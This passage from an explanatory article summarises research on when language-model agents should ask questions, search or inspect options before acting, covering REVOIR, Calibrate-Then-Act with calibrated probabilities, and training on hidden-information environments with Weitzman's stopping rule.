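On simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. When users could easily correct its answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first. Ordinary reasoning agents did not adapt this way, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. More reasoning also made most of the diagnostic models commit earlier.

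### Giving the agent probabilities and costs

Another approach gives the language model both the probabilities and the costs, and leaves the calculation to it. The search agents with a broken tool showed that stating the costs alone isn't enough. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) estimate the relevant probabilities with a separate method, then put them in the prompt along with the costs.

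The starting example is a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize of 1. The agent can guess a box or check one first, but each check multiplies the prize by a known factor. Suppose the boxes have probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28. If the factor is 0.2, the agent should guess the second box without checking, for an expected 0.68, because even a successful check leaves a prize of only 0.2. If the factor is 0.9, the agent should check the second box first, which is worth about 0.87.

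Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of 100 games when it had the probabilities, and in 23% when it didn't. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no agent can use probabilities it doesn't have. With the probabilities in the prompt but reasoning turned off, the model followed the best strategy only 20% of the time, so it needed both the probabilities and reasoning.

In a more realistic test, the model could answer a factual question from memory or search first. Searching multiplied its reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. The model was right 23% of the time from memory and 58% after a search. If the factor is 0.5, the expected reward from searching is 0.5 × 0.58, or 0.29, so the model should search only when its chance of being right from memory is below 29%.

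To estimate that chance, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and corrected its reply using its record on other questions. The correction reduced the average error from 62 percentage points to 3. Most of the original error must have been overconfidence, because the model was so rarely right. An agent that relied on the uncorrected figures would therefore hardly ever have searched.

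In the other test, the model had to read data files in an unknown format. It could check details of the format or just run its code and see whether it worked. A small separate network, trained on 1,400 examples, estimated the format from the filename. It was right 67% of the time, which was about the best possible because the filenames only partly indicated the format.

| Task | Average reward without probabilities | With probabilities |
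|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.476 | 0.625 |
| Factual questions | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| Data files, prompting only | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| Data files, after reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

Scores on the realistic tasks rose only slightly, but the model's behaviour changed more. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it always checked the format before running any code, whatever the penalties. When it was given the probabilities, it ran the code first more often if the penalty for a failed run was small.

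As Ding and colleagues made the filename network less accurate, the benefit of its estimates shrank gradually, and noisy estimates still helped. Overconfident estimates are more harmful. If the prompt puts the model's chance of being right from memory at 60% when the true chance is 20%, the model will answer at once and average a reward of 0.20 instead of the 0.29 it could have had by searching.

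### Training with hidden information

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, train the agent to gather information rather than adding a calculation when it runs. They first solve a mathematical problem, such as stock control. A language model then turns the problem into a simulated business, where the agent must use tools to discover the hidden numbers. Because the solution is already known, scoring needs no judge. A simple default strategy scores 0 and the best possible result scores 1.

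The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on about 2,200 of these environments, covering stock control, delivery routes and negotiation, and tested it on eleven kinds of problem. In one kind, used only for testing, the agent can pay to inspect any number of options before claiming one. It receives that option's value minus the total cost of its inspections.

In one case with 14 options, both the original and the trained model found an option worth 93.29 early on. The original model kept looking to check for a better one. It inspected all 14 at a total cost of 134 and ended with a loss of 40.71. The trained model stopped after eight inspections that cost 27, reasoning that a much better option was unlikely, and ended with a gain of 66.29. The six inspections it skipped would have cost 107, more than the option was worth.

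The economist Martin Weitzman published an exact stopping rule for such problems in 1979, for options whose values are independent. Each uninspected option has a threshold, the value in hand at which inspecting it would just break even. Suppose an option costs 10 to inspect and is equally likely to be worth 0 or 120. Its threshold is 100, because an agent that already has 100 would gain 20 half the time, for an average gain of 10, which equals the inspection cost. The agent inspects the option with the highest threshold first and stops once its best find exceeds every remaining threshold. An agent holding 93.29 should therefore inspect this option, but if inspection cost 20, the threshold would fall to 80 and the agent should not inspect it.

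The case with 14 options makes the training look more effective than it was. Across 100 environments with priced inspections, the average score rose only from 0.310 to 0.376, the smallest gain among the eleven kinds of environment. Gains were also modest, from 0.09 to 0.26, in three kinds that limited the number of inspections. In the five optimisation problems without such a limit, gains ranged from 0.46 to 0.73.

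One possible reason is that an inspection in the training environments used up a turn but carried no separate penalty. In two other examples that Shen and colleagues describe, the trained model inspected all eight items before acting, and in one of them the original model had stopped after four. Inspecting everything is a good habit when inspections carry little penalty, but it doesn't teach a model when to stop. Training with a penalty for each inspection might, but this experiment didn't test that.
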